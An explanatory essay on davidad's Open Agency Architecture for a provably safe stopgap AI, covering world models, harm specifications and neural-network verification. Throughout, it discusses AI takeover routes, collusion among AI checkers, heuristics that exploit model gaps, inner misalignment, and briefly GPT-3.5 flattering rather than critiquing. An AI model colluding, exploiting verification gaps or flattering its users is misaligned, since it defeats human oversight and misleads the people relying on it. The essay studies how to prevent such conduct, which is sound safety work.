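# davidad's Open Agency Architecture (December 2022): its components and core hypotheses

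## What the proposal aims at and why it stops short of full alignment

The Open Agency Architecture is a plan for building one very capable AI system that would protect people from the dangers of other AI systems, without anybody having to trust it to run the future. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, posted it as an early draft in December 2022. Under the plan, people and AI tools would write a formal model of how the world works and a formal list of harms to avoid. A learning algorithm would search for a way of acting that does well at avoiding those harms in the model, a computer would prove limits on the harm it could do, and people would then use it for a limited time. davidad has since replaced the draft with a programme called Safeguarded AI, which he regards as the same kind of architecture.

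### The question and the test

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, offers the plan as his answer to a question he had set himself earlier, under the label of AI neorealism. Which way of building an AI system would help people to end the acute risk period by ethical means, and would not itself bring on dangers worse than those they already face? The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build an AI system that causes an irreversible catastrophe. Transformative AI is the usual term for AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and the plan is for a safe system of that power.

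davidad had in mind several routes to catastrophe. A group could use an obedient AI to destroy the world or take it over. An AI could seize power on its own account, or talk people into adopting its goals. AI systems could acquire nearly all the means of production through a long series of individually innocent transactions, and AI-equipped armies could slide into pre-emptive strikes because neither side can make a credible promise. Several of these need no disobedient machine. Making each AI do what its owner wants would therefore not end the acute risk period, and davidad treats that goal as a subproblem which may not even lie on the critical path.

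Many different functions can score equally well on a training objective but differ on inputs that never came up in training. davidad assumes that, by bad luck, training selects whichever of these functions has the worst implications for human survival. Researchers who reason from present-day networks usually rely on the observed tendency of particular architectures to settle on some solutions and not others. davidad does not, because this tendency might change abruptly as networks grow.

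He calls this a quasi-worst-case assumption, "quasi" because the function is the worst for the whole class of worlds it might be in, so people could still hide from the network the facts that distinguish our world from the others. The later plan makes use of this. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, davidad says that people would discard the AI modules that helped write the world model and train a completely new system, which would learn about the world only through simulations.

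The assumption also concerns only what a network does, so a bad output counts the same whether it comes from hidden scheming or a failure to generalise. Under this assumption, testing on examples cannot provide assurance, because the tied functions agree on the examples. That leaves two options. One is to build a safety property, such as guaranteed shutdown within a time limit, into the training objective itself. The other is to prove something about the finished network that also holds for new inputs. The assumption is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, but a plan that meets it as a design standard does not depend on luck. The standard also rules out easier methods that might have worked.

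davidad's criterion for a good strategy is less demanding about machines and more so about people. The strategy must be a strong Pareto improvement, one that leaves each party better off by its own lights, for a coalition large enough to put it into practice. He has in mind roughly a weighted majority of those whose decisions about AI matter, and he judges the improvement by their actual preferences, supposing them as well informed as they could feasibly be. Safety researchers more often ask whether a method is "competitive", meaning that it costs little in performance. A slower or dearer method can pass davidad's test if the parties who matter would still prefer a world in which all of them use it. A strategy that fails it would, he thinks, need unrealistic victories in governance.

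### A stopgap instead of a sovereign

One much-discussed way to end the acute risk period is a pivotal act, in which a single party uses a powerful AI to do one thing that stops everyone else from building a catastrophic one. The usual example is destroying the world's AI chips. A pivotal process achieves the same end through actions that many parties take together. The term "pivotal process" comes from Kolly and Segerie's April 2023 explanation of the plan, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which davidad proofread, though he does not use the term in his own post. It suits the plan well because representatives of many stakeholders would decide what the system is for.

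What the system would do to end the danger remains vague. davidad describes an AI that defends against other AI, and in a footnote he imagines it building planetary-scale infrastructure during an initial fixed period. Kolly and Segerie mention nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot. The chatbot is an odd example because davidad had himself listed superhuman persuasion as a catastrophe.

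davidad wants a formal property that limits some of the worst outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones, for instance that everyone keeps access to enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. He compares this with the role laws have played in human history, as bright lines around what is definitely bad. The plan does not aim to build an aligned sovereign, which is an AI that people trust to act on humanity's behalf indefinitely because it has the right values. The best-known proposal for those values is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected longer. A builder who aims at CEV has to get almost everything right, because nobody will be able to correct the result. Elsewhere, davidad calls ending the acute risk period a target "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values.

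He stops there mostly for lack of time. He says he would prefer a future in which people can trust AIs as virtuous moral agents, and he expects something like CEV to matter in the long run. But he fears that such work will not succeed before somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human abilities. The architecture would prevent catastrophe, perhaps for some decades, while people work on the philosophy.

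Others would reject an AI sovereign even if one could be built. A commenter on Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* objected that human autonomy would then depend on the sovereign's goodwill, and thought the idea closer to theology than to technology. Another replied that this would not be a concern if the sovereign's will followed one's own. davidad's case relies only on the weaker claim that the worst harms are easier to specify than the good, and does not depend on either commenter being right.

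### The plan in outline

The name of the architecture, and many of its high-level ideas, come from Eric Drexler, a researcher then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Discussion of AI risk had long centred on a single agent that holds its own goals, forms its plans internally and then carries them out. Drexler describes something more like an organisation. People state a goal as a prompt, and a variety of generative models propose plans for it. Other models criticise and compare the proposals, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors watch the results. Drexler stresses that he is describing roles and relationships, and that a model of any ability could fill any of the roles. Dividing the labour does not mean dividing the competence. (His essay came out in February 2023, two months after davidad's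 post, so davidad presumably had the idea from Drexler's earlier work or from conversation.)

Drexler's safeguards work like those of a well-run institution, where no part has to be perfectly aligned because other parts will catch its mistakes. Under the quasi-worst-case assumption, this protection is weak, since the reviewers may fail in the same way or collude. davidad is convinced by Drexler's argument that large ensembles can make collusion very unlikely, but he does not want to rely on it alone. He therefore adds a formal world model, a formal specification of harm and a machine-checkable proof that connects a plan to both, none of which is part of Drexler's model. The end product also differs somewhat from Drexler's. davidad would deploy one top-level policy (a rule, here usually a neural network, that maps what has happened so far to the next action). Although this policy hands most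 tasks to short-lived subordinates, it looks more like the single agent that Drexler wanted to move away from.

At its highest level, the plan separates three activities that a chatbot or a robot controller may run together in one network. The first is learning a model of the world from data and eliciting from people what they want, the second is planning based on that model and those wishes, and the third is acting in real time. davidad's precedent is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves. He reckoned it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. The comparison suggests that separating the model from the planner need not reduce performance, but it doesn't show much more than that, because nobody has to understand MuZero's model, as davidad himself notes, and a game's winning condition is already fixed. Much more is also hidden in the real world than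 in games like Stratego, where players hide pieces from each other, and Kolly and Segerie point out that MuZero copes badly with those games.

Kolly and Segerie divide the plan into four steps, which they compare to learning an unfamiliar game. The first step is to understand the problem, as a new player learns the rules. AI modellers draft the world model and people check it, while other AI services help people express their wishes in the model's formal language. The second step is to devise a plan. A learning algorithm trains policies inside the model, a checking algorithm tries to prove that they stay within the specification, and a bargaining procedure picks one that is acceptable to the stakeholders. In the third step, people examine the solution. They can try to read the network's inner workings or look for ways to break it, and in davidad's version they also compare a report on the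 policy with a report on where the world is heading without it, then vote. Nothing acts on the world until the fourth step, when the top-level policy sets narrow tasks for subordinate agents, each with a tight time limit. People can withdraw the policy and go back to the first step.

davidad rests all this on four hypotheses:

1. Scientific Sufficiency: it is feasible to train a world model that people fully understand and that describes enough of the world, accurately enough, to end the acute risk period.
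2. Deontic Sufficiency: there are humanly understandable measures of harm such that holding all of them near zero makes human survival very probable, and existing science offers the means to hold them there.
3. Model-Checking Feasibility: soon enough to matter, an algorithm could prove high-confidence bounds on a policy's behaviour relative to the model and the specification, with AI speeding up the proof but unable to affect its correctness.
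4. Time-Bounded Optimization: people can train a policy over a limited horizon in such a way that it performs well and still avoids lock-in, a state of the world that later decisions can no longer undo.

Davidad thinks the plan would work if all four hypotheses are true. If one is false, he expects people to find out before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is easy to believe for the third hypothesis, since without a proof there would be nothing to deploy. It is harder to believe for the second, because a harm that nobody thought to write down would not leave a gap in the proof.

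### The charge of routing around the central problem

The most serious objection is that no such division of labour can address the key problem in alignment. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of alignment, made this case five months before davidad's post. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) complained that many proposals try to get round the key problem by having humans and narrow AI services perform a pivotal act. He thinks this problem is that an AI's concepts will not extend smoothly beyond its training as its abilities generalise. A system that followed its makers' goals in training may therefore stop following them just when it becomes powerful.

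davidad expected to hear this, and he opened the discussion under his own post by asking how he would respond to Soares. He supplied two versions of "Nate". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, wrote one of them after davidad had prompted it with some of Soares's criticism of related ideas, and it produced no objection at all, only warm praise for an ambitious project. The other version is a passage headed as Nate's reply to Drexler, and its wording is so close to Soares's essay that it is very probably his own.

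According to that second passage, if an AI is split into services, either the pieces lack the core of intelligence and are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem, "hard parts and all". Drexler, who seems to have taken this passage for machine output as well, rejected the first possibility. He replied in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* that he had never assumed limited intelligence, and had argued only that superintelligent systems find it hard to collude under conditions that are natural to arrange.

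davidad accepts the second half. There is indeed a component with enough general intelligence to be dangerous, davidad answers, and it sits in step 2, where formal specifications and model checking (an algorithm's proof that a property holds in every case the model allows) direct it to the right objective. This meets Soares's worry about concepts more squarely than it may seem to. If the proof covers everything the policy could do within the model, it no longer matters how the policy's own concepts extend to new situations. The whole weight then falls on the model and the specification. davidad also grants part of the charge. If the central problem is to build a system to which humanity would gladly defer forever, then his plan does route around it, and he calls the plan a compromise, or for optimists a contingency plan.

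One commenter, who said they had at most skimmed the post, rejected davidad's definition of the central problem. They considered the problem smaller and thought it arose sooner. For them, it was how to build a system that gains understanding its makers lack, in whatever fields an impressive real-world task requires, without killing them. They argued that this would have to happen in step 1, while people and machines are still writing the world model and have nothing to check anything against. The commenter also saw a risk of a "shell game", in which the part that produces large effects on the world always turns out to be somewhere other than where one is looking.

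davidad's answer turns on a distinction between science and engineering. Step 1, he says, would mostly consolidate science that people already understand, apart from patching some holes where an AI could deduce from the accepted theory that the real dynamics must be different. He thinks such holes are few, because the data people already have leave most open questions of physics undecided, however much computing power one brings to them. The large effects come from engineering. That is where ingenuity much faster than a human's is needed, and it happens in step 2, where the proofs apply.

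This is a good reply to the charge that the plan is a shell game, because it identifies where the hard part of alignment lies, but it does less to make that part safe. Another commenter, who restated a fragment of the plan and liked parts of it, remarked that finding a policy that satisfies the theorem is essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI, and that whatever is able to find it "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". A capable enough search will find policies for which the proof holds in the model but its conclusion is false in the real world. Consolidating known science may also be riskier than it sounds. davidad concedes that unaided humans would struggle to write the formal model, and Kolly and Segerie describe the AI modellers that would help them as language models near the level of AGI. Those systems would be working before any proof exists, with humans reviewing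 their output line by line.

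## Modelling the world and specifying harm

A proof about a plan is only as good as the description of the world it starts from and the list of harms it covers. davidad's Scientific Sufficiency hypothesis concerns the description, and his Deontic Sufficiency hypothesis concerns the list.

### The form of the world model

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is davidad's claim that people can feasibly train a purely descriptive or predictive (and so goal-free) infra-Bayesian world model that specifies "enough critical dynamics accurately enough to end the ...". A group of humans must also fully understand the model, in the way people understand existing science. No one person has to understand all of it, because each expert can vouch for a part, as in science today.

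Kolly and Segerie set out the model's form in the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. S is the set of possible states of the world, A the set of actions open to the system, and O the set of observations it can receive. The world model is a pair of functions:

- an observation function, S → O, which gives what the system can observe of each state;
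- a transition rule, S × A → P_cΔ(S), which takes a state and an action and returns a credal set over next states.

Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over S. A credal set, an element of P_cΔ(S), is a closed convex set of these distributions. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member.

An ordinary Bayesian model would return a single distribution, so the modeller has to weight competing theories even when nobody can say which deserves more weight. If one respectable theory puts the chance that an action blacks out a power grid at 1% and another puts it at 4%, a modeller using credal sets keeps the whole range and judges the action by its worst expected result, here a 4% chance of a blackout. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases like this, where nobody can justify a particular probability. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a market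 crash that a standard pricing formula leaves out. They admit that credal sets do not help with facts nobody has thought of.

davidad also has a mathematical reason. If one applies the transition rule to every outcome that a credal set allows, the result is another credal set, so ordinary risk and Knightian uncertainty can run together through a long chain of events. Researchers have rediscovered the idea many times, under names such as "imprecise probability" and "robust Bayes". He thinks category theory, the mathematics of how structures combine, has now separated the essential concept from each discoverer's quirks and connected it to existing algorithms for model checking.

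davidad leaves out infra-Bayesian physicalism, the most ambitious part of the infra-Bayesian programme. Under physicalism, an agent has to work out from physics which part of the world it is, and every goal takes the form of computations that are valuable in themselves. He considers this promising for something like CEV in the long run but unsafe in a stopgap, because such an agent would be aware of its own situation and would care about consequences without any limit of scope. His world model instead has a fixed boundary between the system and its surroundings, with explicit rules for what crosses it, which is probably also easier to compute. The boundary is a simplification, since the computer that runs the policy is a physical object that someone could interfere with.

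### How wide the sets should be

A commenter under davidad's post showed how much depends on the width of the credal sets, using a standard toy problem in alignment. A powerful AI has to put two strawberries on a plate that match cell for cell, though not molecule for molecule, and has to do nothing else of note. People write a model with levels that run from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates, and they interpret it conservatively, as a convex set K of models that they hope contains something close to reality. The statement to prove is that the policy succeeds in all of them at once:

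min over P in K of P(two matching strawberries and no other high-level effect) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is a small number. If K is too narrow, the theorem can be true and a policy can still do harm because the real world differs from the models. The hope is that for any harmful scheme, at least one model in K represents its effects at the level of strawberries and plates, so that the scheme fails the test. If K is too wide, no policy passes. A pure worst-case analysis would have to allow for every freak motion of molecules. In a credal set, such events keep their tiny probabilities, so a reasonable policy can ignore them.

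The commenter told davidad that much of the plan's unstated work lies in striking this balance, and reported that he agreed a small example should be possible. The balance gets harder to strike the longer the system runs. Suppose the worst model in the set gives a 0.1% chance of disaster on any day. Over ten years the chance rises to about 97%, which makes the guarantee useless. With a worst case of 0.001% a day, the ten-year figure is under 4%. For the same overall guarantee, a system that runs for a decade needs a daily bound about 500 times tighter than one that runs for a week.

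### Who would write the model

The AI services that draft the model, which davidad calls modellers, would start from human ideas and extend the formal vocabulary step by step. Some would look for courses of events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising. A human reviewer would then have to decide whether the surprise is a discovery or a mistake. A version-control system, like those programmers use for code, would record every edit and who had reviewed it, as well as where people defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. Kolly and Segerie add that each change should be small enough for one expert in the field to understand completely.

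Early work on such tools has begun under Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the British research agency ARIA. According to the newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, the programme is seeking version control that treats world models and specifications as structured data rather than plain text. The lab Ink & Switch is building a collaborative software platform for the programme, described in *Introducing GAIOS*.

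Kolly and Segerie mention 2 million scientific papers that the modellers would have to get through, only a handful of which contain crucial information. The model would switch between scales, including chemistry where a robot is running a chemistry experiment and mostly leaving it out elsewhere. Kolly and Segerie think the model can stop at quantum chemistry and omit deeper physics, because a policy that passes the check will avoid risky physics experiments. For this to work, the modellers have to mark everything beyond the model's range as possibly dangerous. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation thought that even modelling at that level was far beyond what was feasible. The commenter said that researchers could not reliably predict by simulation whether a material would be a superconductor, and that simulating a cube one nanometre across could occupy hundreds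 of processor cores for days.

### Why a world model might be simple enough to understand

A common objection to plans that rely on human inspection is that a useful neural network will always exceed anyone's understanding of it. davidad accepts this objection for policies. For world models, he proposes that everything the AI has learned should pass through human understanding before it has large effects, and that people should discard whatever they cannot understand. In Go, for example, the rules are a simple world model, but the best policy goes far beyond anything humans understand.

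In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he made the same point by comparing science with engineering. The best scientific theories are very simple, but a good engineering design such as a graphics chip has billions of components. He therefore expects an AI's solutions to large problems, and the proofs that they work, to be too complex for anyone to follow. But the assumptions behind the proofs would be "barely comprehensible" to the scientific community as a whole, which is enough for an audit.

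The argument is convincing for physics and much of engineering. davidad thinks humanity already has roughly the right theories at the scale of its own infrastructure, and in 2026 he gave supply chains, power grids and drug manufacturing as examples. The argument is less convincing for markets and politics, where nobody has found a short theory that works. A system meant to end the acute risk period would have to anticipate governments and rival AIs as well as power grids. Leaving things out of a model also has a drawback, because modellers have to compensate for every omission with wider credal sets.

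### The cost, and a model that is not a simulator

davidad believed that the world model would be one of the most significant scientific projects in history and would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, Kolly and Segerie report. A later reviewer of their explanation found this very implausible, above all because of the computing it would take. Kolly and Segerie themselves knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size, and it was unclear to them how anyone would train a policy on one.

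By July 2026 davidad was calling this picture of the model a common misunderstanding. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the model is "not a simulator" and could not predict the weather 15 years ahead. People would use it to settle questions such as whether one can prove that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%. An AI would build the proof in pieces, showing that each part of a system behaves well as long as its neighbours do and then joining the results. In physical systems it could use the total energy to bound the chance of a large fluctuation. Neural networks could contribute too, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, the equations of fluid flow are very hard to solve, but it is much easier to measure how far a proposed solution departs from them.

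This removes much of the computation, since a proof does not have to track every molecule. It also differs considerably from the 2022 draft, in which the learning algorithm trains on simulated runs of the world model. Kolly and Segerie compared that model to an ultra-realistic video game.

The remaining cost is the labour of auditing the model, which davidad now says would involve many thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI. A hundred thousand scientists working full-time at £50,000 a year would cost £5 billion annually, which is comparable to the collider's entire construction cost. The old estimate therefore looks too low unless AI does most of the auditing, which would conflict with the scientists' purpose of checking the AI.

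### Software flaws, robot factories and Super Mario

A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explanation asked for a very modest guarantee, that a screen reliably shows which programs are running on a computer. An AI could defeat this by exploiting an undiscovered software flaw. Does the world model have to contain every such flaw? If people have to verify all the hardware and software instead, and verified computers cost more than ordinary ones, the comparison with the collider fails.

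The best answer, from another participant, was that the model does not need to list the flaws, because the checker can reject any action unless it has high confidence that the action does not exploit one. Training would then favour simple actions that are easy to verify. The questioner agreed that bounds on actions are easier to obtain than a proof that the computer has no flaws, but doubted that any such method would soon be competitive for useful work. Persuasion is a harder case than computers, and the questioner did not know how one would even begin to prove that a sentence will not persuade people in ways they would have objected to beforehand.

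Some evidence supports the optimists. In her May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Nora Ammann cites seL4, a small, formally verified operating-system core. Components of this kind withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. She adds that the effort of proof has scaled poorly with system size, and hopes AI will change that.

The reviewer who rejected the cost estimate also proposed a harder test, which was to build and run a robot-producing factory designed by a superhuman AI and prove that it is safe. The reviewer found it quite implausible that davidad's approach could achieve this, and regarded it as close to the minimum that a useful system should manage. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, davidad describes a similar but narrower case, a factory that makes factories for protective masks. Verification would establish that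 the robots make only masks and not, for example, drones. Narrowing the product makes the proof more believable. A factory for general-purpose robots would be much harder to prove safe, because the danger lies in what the robots do after they leave it.

The most damaging gap is the lack of a small working example. The roadmap that Kolly and Segerie published with davidad's help scheduled a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" for the third quarter of 2023, with electricity grids to follow. One of the two reviewed the project about two years later, found nothing of the kind, and called the lack of prototypes their main concern. Someone should have built the toy by then if it was easy, and people ought to know if it was hard. Neither Vanessa Kosoy, one of the inventors of infra-Bayesianism, nor a reader who had studied it under her for half a year could tell what "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" meant.

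Most of the effort has gone into theory. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) develops a general framework for describing open systems and how they interact, with Petri nets (diagrams of how resources move through a process) and simple deterministic machines as detailed examples. According to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), Myers, Libkind and others were to give the full account in a 300-page "thesis" by September 2026. In his July interview, davidad still expected it that September.

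The thesis does not seem to have appeared by early December. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the intended result, a single dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages, but announces no release. In the 27 August seminar talk *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, Nachmany (2026) still relied on the 2025 paper and listed worked examples for simple machines among the next steps. The programme's public ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026), last updated on 9 September, has three posts and no thesis. One post models a gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a chip factory as Petri nets. It usefully shows that one formalism can represent all three, but the strawberry problem calls for an example in which the credal sets allow a good policy and rule out a bad one.

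### What counts as harm

davidad raised one comparison himself, with the "provably beneficial AI" of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He had once sided with critics who argued that no formal model can prove anything about real effects, because the map is not the territory. He now agrees with Russell that good enough maps are plausible, though probably only with credal sets, whereas Russell mostly uses ordinary probabilities. They also differ on how a machine should learn what people want. Russell's methods infer it from human behaviour. davidad prefers conversation, with the results written in a formal language that people can read. He thinks this can work because humanity does not need to load much of its values into a machine at this stage.

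The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis turns that belief into a precise claim. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions in the world model. The hypothesis is that there exists a set of humanly understandable features of finite trajectories, each with a value in (−∞, 0], such that:

- if all the features are near 0, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable;
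- technologies within reach of existing science can, with high probability, hold all the features at 0.

No feature can rise above 0, so a plan cannot make up for one harm with a surplus somewhere else, and it gains nothing by going further once a harm is absent. The term "deontic" refers to this logic of prohibitions.

davidad expects the features to express some property Q that lies between two moral standards:

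All principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't kill everyone

The first arrow means that any course of events that satisfies humanity's considered principles also satisfies Q, so Q never rules out a good future. The second arrow guarantees that Q excludes the worst outcome. Davidad calls the gap between the two ends a vast moral gulf. Many properties could fit inside it, and the builders have to find only one.

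Davidad's main candidate for specifying harm comes from work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries. One can describe the boundary of a living thing as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates its inside from its outside. Once we know the state of these variables, knowing the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. A person's blanket is roughly their skin and senses. Most features in the specification would measure how far the AI's actions break through such blankets, at several levels of the world model.

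A specification of this kind covers both violent attacks and pandemic viruses, because both cross the boundary from outside. Cancer develops inside it. According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad accepts that the system probably could not prevent every cancer death, because that would conflict with preserving boundaries. This is a reasonable limitation for a stopgap. Some of the catastrophes he fears are harder to cover. An AI could buy up the means of production through a long series of lawful trades without breaking through anyone's skin, and persuasion reaches people through their senses like any other speech. His further demand that everyone keep enough resources for their previous standard of living would help with the buying but not with the persuasion.

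He compares the approach to protecting one's hearing. Someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that a concert is safe for the ears if it stays below 80 decibels. The comparison makes it plausible that avoiding harm takes less knowledge than creating something good. But scientists know how noise damages an ear, and they can express the safe limit as a single number. Kolly and Segerie also say davidad hopes for specifications that hold for a few weeks until someone finds a better solution, while in the original post the system could run for decades. They consider it risky to rely on a partial specification for that long.

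davidad makes one exception, for an initial fixed period while the system builds its infrastructure. During this period, he would score only the difference that the system's own actions make, because wars and murders will already be keeping some features well below 0 and the system cannot stop them at once. Ammann's plan keeps a similar idea, suggesting limits on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. These limits depend heavily on the baseline. If the world model gives a high chance of catastrophe without the system, a fairly dangerous plan can still count as an improvement.

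### Can people judge a formal specification?

The AI services that help people formalize their wishes, which davidad calls elicitors, would also test the resulting requirements. Some would search for trajectories that satisfy every written requirement but that people would still strongly disapprove of. A second version-control system would track the requirements, and people would have to revise a requirement whenever the part of the world model it refers to changed.

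davidad put the obvious objection to himself. Nobody carries a formal specification of their wishes around in their head, and people judge formal statements badly once these run to a few hundred lines. In the end they would use informal judgement to decide whether the specification is any good, so why not apply that judgement to the plans directly? He answers that informal judgement is inconsistent, both between people and within one person, and that it copes even worse with plans than with outcomes. The right concepts may also make the specification "shockingly compact". If they do not, he points to Google's code, which has several billion lines, each reviewed by at least three people. AI assistants could help, but because they are often untruthful, reading their explanations cannot replace understanding the specification itself.

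The comparison with Google is weaker than it looks. Programmers review code before it runs, but much of its reliability comes from learning from what goes wrong afterwards. Nobody can correct a specification of human survival in that way. The most important safeguard in this part of the plan is therefore the elicitors' search for bad trajectories, and the quality of that search depends on AI systems that nobody has yet verified.

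### How to test the two hypotheses

People could test Scientific Sufficiency long before they model the whole world. A team could write a credal-set model of one regional power grid, fix it in advance and compare it with a year of real events. They would count how often the observed frequencies fell outside the model's ranges, and check whether any useful policy still passed verification. If they could avoid surprises only by widening the sets until no useful policy passed, the hypothesis would be false for the grid and hard to believe for the world. A good result would be weaker evidence, because few events on a grid are caused by someone looking for gaps in the model. A fair test would therefore include a strong AI whose task is to find those gaps.

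A proposed list of features fails Deontic Sufficiency if there is even one course of events in which every feature stays near 0 and humanity still dies out or permanently loses control. People can start looking for such counterexamples now, using today's AI systems, before the world model is finished. A list that survived years of search by systems more capable than the people who wrote it would deserve some trust, although no search can establish that it is complete. The claim that existing science can hold the features at 0 needs separate evidence, which nobody can provide until someone has designed the defences.

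## Proving that a plan is safe and limiting it in time

People who trust their world model and list of harms still need a policy, and a reason to believe that it avoids those harms in every case the model allows. davidad's third hypothesis is that a computer can prove that a policy does this. His fourth is that a deadline can stop the policy's influence from becoming permanent.

### The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis

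davidad puts the hypothesis cautiously. It "could become feasible" to train policies by reinforcement learning in such a way that a model-checking algorithm can prove high-confidence bounds on their performance, relative to the world model and the safety requirements. The algorithm must itself be formally verified, and it must work with credal sets. It may use very capable AI heuristics, which are rules of thumb for where to search next, but these may affect only the cost of the computation and never the correctness of its result. All this must also arrive soon enough that a coalition able to carry out the plan would gain by switching to it.

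Developers would train the policies to be checkable, and could give up some performance to make proofs about them easier. The hypothesis therefore does not require a checker that can handle every network.

### How the search for a proof works

A learning algorithm trains a policy inside the world model. In Kolly and Segerie's version, language models supply some initial ideas. A verified simulator then generates scenarios in which the policy does as badly as the model permits, and the algorithm trains the policy on these. davidad likens this to adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs chosen to make it fail. Unlike adversarial training, which deals only with the failures that somebody finds, the simulator would also prove a limit on how bad the remaining failures can be.

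The method for this is branch and bound. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows why it is needed with a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds these results. Since x₂ cancels out, the output is 2x₁ and cannot exceed 2. A method that keeps only a range for each number takes little compute but misses the cancellation. It bounds the sum and the difference at 2 each, and therefore the output at 4. This bound is sound, because the true maximum never exceeds it, but loose.

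Branch and bound tightens the bound by splitting the inputs into cases. Suppose any output above 2.6 would be dangerous. Splitting the range of x₂ in half lowers the bound to 3, and splitting it into quarters lowers it to 2.5, which proves the network safe. Splitting the range of x₁ does not lower the bound, because the case with the largest x₁ still has a bound of 4.

A good heuristic would therefore choose x₂ and finish after four cases, while a bad or malicious one could keep choosing x₁ until the time ran out. Neither could push the bound below the true maximum of 2, because the same arithmetic produces the bound whichever heuristic chooses the split.

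A successful search produces a certificate, which is a record of the cases and their bounds. A small program then accepts or rejects it. People would have to understand that program in detail, but not the policy or the rest of the proof. If the search finds no proof, the policy may be dangerous, or the search may have been too weak.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a policy's chance of causing harm at each step is known only to lie between 0.1% and 0.3%, whatever has happened before. A checker has to assume the worst value at every step, so the upper bound on the chance of harm is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%, over 100 steps and about 3% over 10. If the stakeholders accept at most a 5% chance of harm, only the 10-step run passes.

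A weak search gives a looser bound. If the algorithm has so far proved only that the chance is below 0.5% per step, its bound for 100 steps is 39%. More computing power could lower this to 26% but no further, because the rest comes from uncertainty in the world model. To certify 100 steps at 5%, people would need a better model or a more cautious policy, with a worst case of about 0.05% per step.

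### Hidden misalignment and collusion

Inner misalignment is the worry that training produces a network with its own goals, which behaves well in training but badly in new situations. Since davidad judges a network only by its outputs, a proof that covers every output the model allows would also address this worry. The proof would cover the whole network, whereas people who study a network's inner workings understand only its most interpretable parts.

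AI systems that check one another might collude. davidad is confident in large ensembles but not in small groups. In an unconstrained game between two players, such as a debate in which two AIs argue before a human judge, he expects the chance of collusion to approach certainty as the systems become superintelligent. He would therefore have the AIs inside the checker help compute tighter bounds, a job that seems to him to give them little to collude about and to be a poor way to coordinate with other systems or seek power.

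I think this is right about false proofs, but the heuristics would still have some influence over which true statements get proved. They could search hard for a proof about one policy and give up early on another. If the world model has a gap, the heuristics could exploit it just by helping the policies that use the gap to pass first. Developers could reduce this risk by giving every candidate policy several independently trained heuristics.

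### What verifiers can do so far

In 2023 Kolly and Segerie were encouraged by the pace of progress. The best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The largest network had 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

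Most of these problems are much narrower than davidad's. For the largest network, the tools had to establish whether small changes to the pixels of a given picture could change how the network classified it. In davidad's problem, a policy has to be safe in every situation it might encounter over many steps, and its actions affect which situations come next.

The competition's control problems come closer to this, but they are tiny. One concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone's controller, which has 275 parameters and six input dimensions. Another covers the whole range of states in nine control tasks, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and the states have two to six dimensions. The sizes were the same a year earlier, in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. But the α,β-CROWN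 team reported in 2025 that a new technique cut the running time of such stability proofs by more than half. Volunteers propose the problems, so their sizes do not mark a hard limit, but these networks are very far from a policy that could protect the world.

Verification is also hard in theory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that it is NP-complete for networks built from the most common simple units, so a method that always reaches an answer can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Memory is a more immediate limit. They halved the peak memory by splitting the work between two graphics chips, but this way of splitting it required cruder ranges inside the network. On a six-layer network, the bounds became looser by more than 700 units, which left them sound but useless for most purposes.

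Training a network to be checkable makes more of its answers provable but lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one network trained this way classified 84% of the test pictures correctly. For 66%, a verifier could also prove that the answer would stay the same under any change of up to 2 parts in 255 per pixel. For changes of up to 8 parts, the figures for a similar network fell to 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly. This loss of accuracy might be acceptable for a stopgap, but a policy that has to defend against other AI systems needs to be nearly as capable as they are.

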